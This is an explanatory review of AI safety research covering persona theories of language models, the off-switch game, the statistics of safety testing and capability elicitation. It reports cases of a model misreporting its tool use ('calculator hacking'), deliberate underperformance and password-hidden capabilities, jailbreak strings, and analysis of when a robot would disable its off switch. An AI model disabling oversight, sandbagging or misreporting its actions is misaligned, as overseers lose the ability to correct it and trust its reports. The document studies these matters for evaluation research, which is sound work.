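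This is hard to reconcile with the strict operating-system view, because a pure predictor should expect a fair coin to be fair. The other views can all accommodate it. On the shoggoth view, the language model itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On the story view, it has learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like. On the relaxed operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the language model writes, including the user's lines. Marks and colleagues don't give an explanation based on the router view. That view is about who is speaking, so it explains less here, where the speaker is always the user.

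The experiment can't show whether the language model has preferences of its own (the "shoggoth" view) or the Assistant's preferences are leaking into it, because the testers took the list of preferred tasks from the Assistant's choices. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find a preference in the language model that the Assistant doesn't share.

Marks and colleagues see some evidence against a strong shoggoth, a language model with firm goals of its own, in how a model behaves outside dialogue. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem. It treated the sentence as part of a computer file and filled in the rest, as a base model might. A strong shoggoth would presumably show some sign of its goals there, unless it had learned to pursue them only in conversations. They conclude that none of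 these observations provides much evidence about which view is right.

### Mistakes that no person would make

AI assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't seem to fit any character. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine them persuading a person.

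Marks and colleagues attribute all of this to poor acting. Suppose a character in a story says water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may have some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues argue that only the last would be evidence against their theory, and they think chatbots' typical mistakes are of the first two kinds. They compare the gibberish to getting the author drunk.

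This defence may be correct, but it is too easy to use. *R²A* (2026), a paper that builds on the theory, writes the chance of an output *τ* as a sum over the possible states *z* of the persona, given a task *x* and a description of the persona *p*:

*π*(*τ* | *x*, *p*) = ∫ *q*(*z* | *x*, *p*) *P*(*τ* | *x*, *z*) d*z*

Here *q* is the chance that the language model selects a given state, and *P* is the chance that it produces the output once it has selected that state. If a chatbot miscounts letters 30% of the time, then 30% of the time it may be playing an Assistant who can't count, or it may always be playing one who can count but fails 30% of the time. The outputs are the same in both cases. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term had a similar problem, since for any version of the model, some error curve would make it fit.

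Here too, the remedy is to study one factor separately. Researchers could ask the same language model to count the letters while playing a spelling teacher in a short story. If it reliably succeeds, it has the skill, and the Assistant's failure needs another explanation. The claim about 9.11 and 9.9 is already hard to attribute to a lack of skill, because the systems that make it are generally good at mathematics.

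The theory would fail, for example, if a system pursued a hidden aim through many different characters, none of whom had that aim. Testers could look for this kind of deception by training a detector on the network's activity when characters lie, then trying it on a system they have built to deceive by switching from one character to another. If the detector doesn't flag the deception, they will know that it can miss the same kind in other systems.

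The results on emergent misalignment could also have counted against the theory, though perhaps less easily than it seems. If careless programmers in the invented example wrote insecure code as often as malicious ones, the malicious Assistant's weight would never rise above 10%, so a supporter could have explained a much weaker result by saying that careless people write most bad code. The theory predicts a rise from 1% with either set of numbers, so no rise would have been a problem for it. But most of the findings that Marks and colleagues cite were published before they wrote, and their evidence would be stronger if they stated the numbers before running the experiment.

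They themselves also question the evidence from inside the networks, because patterns that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than patterns it learns later. Researchers would then find mostly the first kind. One study found that under 1% of the patterns it identified were specific to post-trained models, but the true share is higher if such patterns are harder to find. Those found so far often concern refusals, false information and questions about the system's own emotions, so even a small share could matter a great deal for safety.

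### Tests since February 2026

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the theory. It reports that simple classifiers detect emotional content as accurately from a base model's internal activity as from a post-trained model's, so post-training did not create the ability to represent emotion. The result supports the claim that post-training reuses what is already there. It is not evidence about whether the theory is exhaustive, because even a shoggoth would need to represent emotions to play the Assistant. It is also open to the streetlight objection.

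Post-training seems to add a kind of self-recognition. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can tell when they are producing a text themselves. When a post-trained model plays a pirate, a dragon or Shakespeare, what it recognises depends on how surprising the text is to that character compared with the Assistant. The Assistant therefore remains a point of reference even while the model is playing someone else. This is consistent with leakage, but also with an Assistant who is acting the pirate.

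Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from the persona rather than the language model playing it. They turned books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story partway and let language models play the characters from there. At every decision they compared the character's choice with what the same model did without the persona. In three choices out of four, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious, holding back where the character would have pressed on. Predicting how a chatbot will play a ruthless character therefore requires knowing the model's default behaviour as well as the character. The experiment doesn't show whether the caution comes from the Assistant or from the underlying language model.

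A theory that attributes all of an AI system's behaviour to personas could still be wrong to focus on one of them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of what might count as an individual mind in AI systems, accepts that the Assistant persona has a privileged place, but notes that the "evil" persona from research on emergent misalignment also recurs unprompted.

### The off-switch game

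*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a far narrower case. A robot can take an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, for a value of *U*; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or press the switch.

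Suppose the human is rational, meaning they always allow actions with positive *U* and stop those with negative *U*. Let *P* be the expected gain, E[max(*U*, 0)], and *L* the expected loss, E[max(−*U*, 0)]. Acting at once is worth *P* − *L*, because the robot takes the losses along with the gains. Waiting is worth *P*, because the human stops every harmful action. Waiting is therefore better than acting by *L* and better than switching off by *P*. As long as the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to leave the switch alone.

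The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about *U*. If the robot assumed that the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be its single best choice.

### A human who makes mistakes

Real people press the wrong button. The following calculation is an illustration, and its fixed error rate is simpler than anything Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *ε*, whatever the action. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *ε* and a harmful one with probability *ε*, so waiting is worth

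(1 − *ε*)*P* − *εL*

Subtracting the value of acting, *P* − *L*, leaves an advantage of *L* − *ε*(*P* + *L*). This is positive only if *ε* is less than *L*/(*P* + *L*).

For example, let *U* be +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Then *P* is 9 and *L* is 1, and the advantage of waiting disappears at an error rate of 0.1.

| Human's error rate | Waiting | Acting at once | Advantage of waiting |
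|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The robot is right 90% of the time, so it has no reason to defer to someone who is right less often. A larger possible loss makes it tolerate more errors. If the bad outcome were −50, *L* would be 5, and the robot would defer to anyone who erred less than 36% of the time. As the robot becomes more certain that the action is good, *L* shrinks towards zero, and so does the error rate it will tolerate.

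The assumption that the human is perfectly rational fails one of the four conditions for a harmless assumption, because it changes the answer to the question the game is about, which is whether the robot waits. If the human errs 11% of the time, the value of waiting falls only from 9 to 7.9, but that is enough to reverse the robot's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not leave the rational human in place. Their example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. They show that a robot which is certain of *U* will defer only to a perfectly rational human, which agrees with the formula when *L* is zero. For less certain robots, they describe the belief about *U* with a bell curve that has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and derive the advantage of waiting over the better of the other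 two options:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how fast that chance rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were.

The shape of the belief matters a lot. The two-outcome example has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation lowers *L* from 1 to about 0.25, because most of the possible losses are small. If the human errs at a fixed rate, the robot stops deferring when that rate reaches about 3% instead of 10%.

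Their imperfect human also differs from the one in the illustration because she is "noisily rational", meaning she errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* makes her less reliable. The next illustration again uses a robot that is 90% sure its action is good, and compares two humans. One errs 15% of the time regardless of the stakes, and the other is noisily rational, with *β* set so that she also errs 15% of the time when the stakes are 10.

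| Gain or loss at stake | Acting at once | Waiting, fixed 15% error | Waiting, noisily rational | Noisy human's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 16 | 15 | 17.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 80 | 75 | 90 | Almost 0 |

The robot never waits for the human with the fixed error rate. It ignores the noisily rational human when the stakes are small but defers to her once they exceed about 13, as a designer would want. This pattern comes from the assumption that people are most reliable when the stakes are highest. That assumption is plausible for someone choosing between a good and a bad restaurant, but less so for an operator who has to approve a complicated action she doesn't understand, and it doesn't fit the toddler at all.

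Later work supports the claim that the robot's deference depends on both its uncertainty and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human first send the robot a message about her preferences. It finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, since the robot in the first table is just as uncertain at an error rate of 20% and still acts. Designers also can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will readily defer but will be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

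In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell et al. are explicit about much of what their model leaves out, including a second human, a cost for disabling the switch and a series of decisions. They still believe that its main insight, that agents should be uncertain about the value of their actions, extends to situations with many people and machines, deception and physical coercion. They don't derive this for those cases, so it is a conjecture.

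One omission they single out can reverse the result. In the game, the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, find out *U* in some other way without any loss, and then act only if *U* is positive. In the example with gains and losses of 10, this strategy would be worth 9, the same as waiting for a perfect human. Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.5, so the robot would disable the switch, even though it was uncertain at the start and the human is more reliable than its first guess.

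## What a test that found nothing supports

Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint finished it a month later. How much the April failure should have lowered estimates of the first checkpoint's ability depends on the test's detection probability, which is the chance that the test would show a capability if the system had it.

### Detection probability

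Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system can carry out a certain attack. She gives it a test with no false positives, meaning that a system without the capability never passes, and the system fails. Either it lacks the capability, which had a probability of 0.7, or it has the capability and the test missed it. If *d* is the detection probability, a miss had a probability of 0.3(1 − *d*). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system has the capability is now the probability of a miss divided by the total probability of a failure:

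0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7]

| Detection probability | Chance of the capability after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A test that finds nothing can be nearly decisive evidence that a capability is absent. But it is worthless if the capability had no chance to appear, as when testers look for concealment on a network with no monitoring to evade.

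The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong, taken literally. If a capable system is more likely than an incapable one to pass a test, it must also be less likely to fail it, so a failure counts at least slightly against the capability. A failure is no evidence only if the test would come out the same either way. Sober borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only large fish. The catch is no evidence that small fish are absent, because they would have slipped through the net.

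The saying does describe a common mistake, though. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it in 1995 as the title of a note for doctors, who often took a trial with no statistically significant result as proof that a treatment didn't work. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had found a significant benefit, yet together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by about a fifth. Most of the trials were too small to detect a benefit of that size reliably.

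Real tests also have false positives, for instance when a grader mistakes a harmless answer for a dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule that allows for them. A test that finds nothing multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀), where *q*₁ is the chance that the test finds something in a dangerous system and *q*₀ is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, a 30% chance of danger falls to 5%. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the 30% only to 22%, so even attackers who usually succeed against dangerous systems can provide little evidence when they fail.

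Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, calls the mathematics elementary and concludes from it that testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the test on a positive control, a system they know has the capability, and checking how often the test finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish the result, and without it nobody can say how much evidence a clean test provides.

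### The rule of three

For a chatbot that answers millions of people, the question is often how frequently it does something, not whether it can. Suppose that the behaviour appears in each of *n* independent trials with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the rate, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

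(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
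| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

For 20 trials the shortcut gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper limit. If the true rate were 1%, about one in twenty tests of 300 trials each would still find nothing. The 95% does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the researcher had reason to believe before the test.

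The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that researchers often use to test chatbots. If a chatbot refuses all 520, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. How reassuring that is depends on how common the harm would be in an unsafe system. Suppose again that a researcher sees a 30% chance that a chatbot is unsafe, and that an unsafe chatbot gives harmful answers twice as often as an acceptable one. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 refusals lower the 30% to 3%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 refusals lower it only to 25%, because either chatbot would probably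 refuse all or nearly all of the prompts.

With the higher pair of rates, even a run with one harmful answer is reassuring. An unsafe chatbot would give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer lowers the 30% to about 6%. Kaur uses results like these to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Benchmarks can provide strong evidence about common harms, but no benchmark of a practical size can do so for very rare ones. Kaur thinks developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence and say that they are doing so.

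All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a chatbot that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each template and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to them. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 prompts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial in Kaur's sense.

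The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose a chatbot never gives dangerous help in English but does so for 5% of harmful requests in Portuguese. Three hundred clean trials in English correctly bound the rate of dangerous help in English but not in Portuguese. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another but only 0.06 for similarity to the real messages. However, most of those messages were ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attackers' messages.

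### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three counts every clean trial the same, whether the chatbot would always refuse that question or just happened to refuse it this time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it was asked each one once and always chose the most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question, with some randomness in the choice of words. For Phi-4 the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

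The chance that a particular question produces the behaviour is called its elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. They found that as a set of questions grows, the highest elicitation probability in it tends to rise in a regular way. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, then

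−ln(−ln *Q*) ≈ *α* + *β* ln *n*

where *α* and *β* are constants. They fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger *n*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). As *n* grows from 100 to 1,000, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by two thirds again.

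| Questions | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have found nothing. But among 100,000 questions, one is forecast to work about once in every 60 attempts, and a determined user could easily try it that many times.

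Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific answer, although many other answers would also have been harmful. When they used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

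A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the forecasts depend heavily on the ten questions at the top of the sample. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large question sets from the same source, so their method extends a test to more questions of the same kind, but not to new kinds.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many answers from the model. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from an altered copy. They add a pattern to the copy's internal activity that makes it more likely to give harmful answers, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in 10, and the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer. Five hundred answers from the copy will include about 50 harmful ones, each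 with a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones.

In their experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester who can only send messages can't use it. The researchers also found that innocuous rewording of a question could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't rule out a high probability for another.

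OpenAI has tried to make the test questions resemble real use by taking them from real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release they counted again in real conversations with the new model. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

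That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the behaviours differ greatly in how common they are and many rates change little between releases. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and large changes like these are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

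Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even when a test uses real users' messages, the model's behaviour can depend on details of the surrounding software that testers might not think to copy.

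They also stated their detection limit in advance, predicting that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their check after release found none. That rate is the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. They acknowledge that the method cannot reliably detect much rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

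### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Developers often want to go beyond these bounds and conclude from a system's failure on their tests that it lacks a dangerous capability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three premises behind this inference: the testers considered every relevant way the system could cause harm, success at the proxy tasks is necessary for success at the real task, and the testers adequately brought out the system's capabilities.

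The detection probability depends on every premise, so three assumptions that each sound fairly safe can together make a weak test. Suppose a system can cause serious harm in some way, and there is a 90% chance that the testers have thought of that way. If they have, there is an 80% chance that a system capable of the harm can also do their proxy task. If it can, there is a 70% chance that they can get it to show this. The detection probability is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, and a test that finds nothing lowers a 30% chance of danger only to 18%.

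In their paper, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assess each premise separately for misuse by people and for harm that an AI system causes on its own. To cover every threat from misuse, testers must find every method that an attacker could find. They may manage this against amateurs, but it is much harder against a government with its own experts. A system acting on its own might find methods that no one has thought of.

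Failure on a proxy task rules out success on the real task only if the real task requires the skill that the proxy tests. A proxy can be difficult, realistic and closely related to the real task without meeting that condition. For example, an agent that fails a laboratory's reverse engineering test might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. The failure would rule out a break-in only if every route into the network required reverse engineering. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers who understand attackers well might justify the claim that a skill is necessary for misuse, but they see no clear way to justify it for a system that might take a route no human would.

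For misuse, elicitation is adequate if testers get at least as much out of the system as an attacker could. Developers can give testers advantages over attackers, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the system further, but these advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. For a system acting on its own, there is no human attacker to compare with, so testers would have to come close to the limit of what the system can do.

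### How elicitation changes results

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how far short of that limit testers can fall. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. Researchers at Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the errors on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The model is now old, but the example is still useful because only the testers' methods changed.

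Researchers can measure what an elicitation method misses by hiding a capability in a model themselves and checking whether the method recovers it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Training these models on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden capability without the password.

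In 2025, another group hid skills in models more thoroughly and compared several methods of recovering them. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, careful prompting recovered the hidden knowledge, while adding patterns to the network's internal activity did not. On programming tasks, prompting failed too, and the group had to train the models further to recover the skill. A laboratory that relied on prompting would therefore have had a good chance of detecting the hidden knowledge but little of detecting the programming ability.

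These models are positive controls of the kind Kaur recommends, but they have limits. Bringing out a skill that someone deliberately hid behind a password may be a different problem from bringing out one when nobody has yet found the right tools or instructions. Further training also needs examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have none for a type of attack that nobody has discovered. A system that deliberately underperformed in tests would make detection harder still, so a control without that tendency would lead testers to overestimate their chances of detecting a skill.

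A test's result also depends on how much computation the system can use. In May 2026, AISI published time horizons for hacking tasks. A time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a system completes with a given probability, here 80%. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It warned that this limit "understates what frontier models can do". On its cyber ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

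AISI kept the low limit so that results would be comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The suite contains six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 completed the sixth on every attempt, so its earlier failures on that task were not due to a lack of skill.

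AISI also explained in full what Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes means. The model should complete four out of five hacking tasks of that length if it works in AISI's own setup, has 2.5 million tokens per task and gets tasks that resemble those in the suite. If someone leaves out these conditions and writes "Claude Sonnet 4.5 can handle hacking tasks of up to 16 minutes", a reader could easily take a result from a deliberately restricted test as the most that the system can do.

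A test can also be too easy to provide an upper bound on what a model can do. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. The longest of these would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

### Whether tests can provide an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from the evidence on elicitation that tests can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited all of a system's capabilities, and new tools or further training might always turn a failure into a success.

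Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how far a lower bound can lag behind the truth. They assume that we can rank dangers on a single scale, and that tests detect a danger of level *u* at a rate *r*(*u*). If a system's true level is *Y*, the chance that the highest level detected is no more than *y* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *Y*

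Suppose a system is at level 8 on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and the detection rate is a constant 1 per level. The tests then underestimate the system by one level on average, and there is a 37% chance that they detect nothing above level 7. If nobody has written tests for dangers above level 6, the average shortfall grows to three levels, and it will keep growing as systems improve because the estimate can never exceed 6. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and detection rates are hard to measure, but the model shows why testers need to write harder tests before systems seem to require them.

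Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, agrees that no set of tests can guarantee that future methods will never get a system to do something, but he thinks probabilistic upper bounds are attainable. Testers would record how much money, labour and computation they used on elicitation, measure how results improve as these increase, and predict what 10 or 100 times as much would achieve. They would give the prediction as a 95% range, and if the top of that range crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would have to treat the system differently.

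Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of attacks after testers spend $10,000 on elicitation, 30% after $100,000 and 40% after $1 million. If the trend continues, it will complete 50% for an attacker who spends $10 million. Given the errors in past forecasts of this kind, the figure might be as high as 65%. If the developer has promised extra security for any agent that could reach 60%, it must now provide that security, even though no test has produced a score above 40%.

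This would answer part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection. A bound for an attacker with $10 million requires testers to find only what that money could get the system to do, not the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart say that for misuse, testers need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit. A system acting on its own has no such budget, so it is much less clear what testers would be forecasting.

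The method also depends on steady trends. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from better scaffolding, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from earlier results. Hobbhahn answers that testers can learn how wrong their past predictions were and widen their ranges to match. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good record of predictions would justify some confidence, but note that no such record exists for forecasts of future models. They also worry that AI systems may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to build such a record. Testers could start by publishing predictions for existing systems, since later elicitation would show how accurate they were.

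### Publishing the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that any regulation based on AI tests should require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so would alert attackers to a new method. If a developer couldn't justify an assumption, it could still report the test results, but it couldn't use them to claim anything about the system beyond the tests.

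Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators stop development if tests show unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for systems acting on their own. A regulator who shared that view and adopted the whole proposal would therefore have to halt work on such systems now. Someone who rejects that conclusion could still support the requirement to publish.

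The published list's usefulness would depend on whether anyone can check its assumptions. Williams and colleagues could check their assumption that simulated conversations resembled real ones by counting the misbehaviour again after OpenAI released the model. The assumption that testers have elicited a capability adequately is harder to check. A later success can show that it was false, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo, but further failures might mean only that the testers still haven't found the right method.

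## Conditions of use that tests leave out

Researchers can check some of the assumptions behind a test by restoring a missing condition and running the test again. They have done this for each of four simplifications that many tests of AI systems share. The system works without a human user, it receives the whole task in one message, a program decides whether it succeeded, and the testers assume that it behaves as it would in ordinary use. Most of the simplified tests overstated how well AI systems do in practice, but some understated it, and the size of the error varied a lot.

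### No human user

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the standard test, a language model receives the full question with all the possible answers and often has to reply with a single letter. People don't use chatbots like this. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how well such scores predict the results when a person asks the model questions.

The researchers chose 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and recruited 650 people online for their main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it however they liked, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times with no person involved.

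When the models could reply only with a letter, their scores differed from those of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer in their own words reduced the difference to 10 points. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people on their own, but significantly worse than GPT-4o by itself, so the test without people overstated how accurate its users would be. There was no such drop with Llama. Chang and colleagues found that people's questions are less clear than the benchmark's, which lowers accuracy, but that people sometimes notice when a chatbot's reasoning is wrong, which raises it. Llama's users had more mistakes to notice than GPT-4o's did.

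The error therefore depended on the model, so it affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when both worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who first tried each question themselves. A company that used the scores without people to choose between the two would pick the better model, but would overestimate the benefit to its users by a factor of three to five.

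The chatbot's scores also gave little indication of which questions people using it would get right. The correlation between the two sets of scores across questions was about 0.45, but it would have been about 0.9 if people with the chatbot had performed just like the chatbot alone. The participants also had an advantage over most real users because they started with a written question to pass on, while someone with a strange pain or a legal problem first has to work out what to ask.

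For dangerous skills, the equivalent question is how much more people can do with AI than without it, which researchers call uplift. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that add up to a complete attack.

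On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If about half the participants complete a challenge, chance alone can produce a gap of 16 points between two groups of 78 people. The gap can be larger among novices because they made up only part of each group.

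Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. Safety training also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. Tests with a model's safeguards switched off leave out these refusals.

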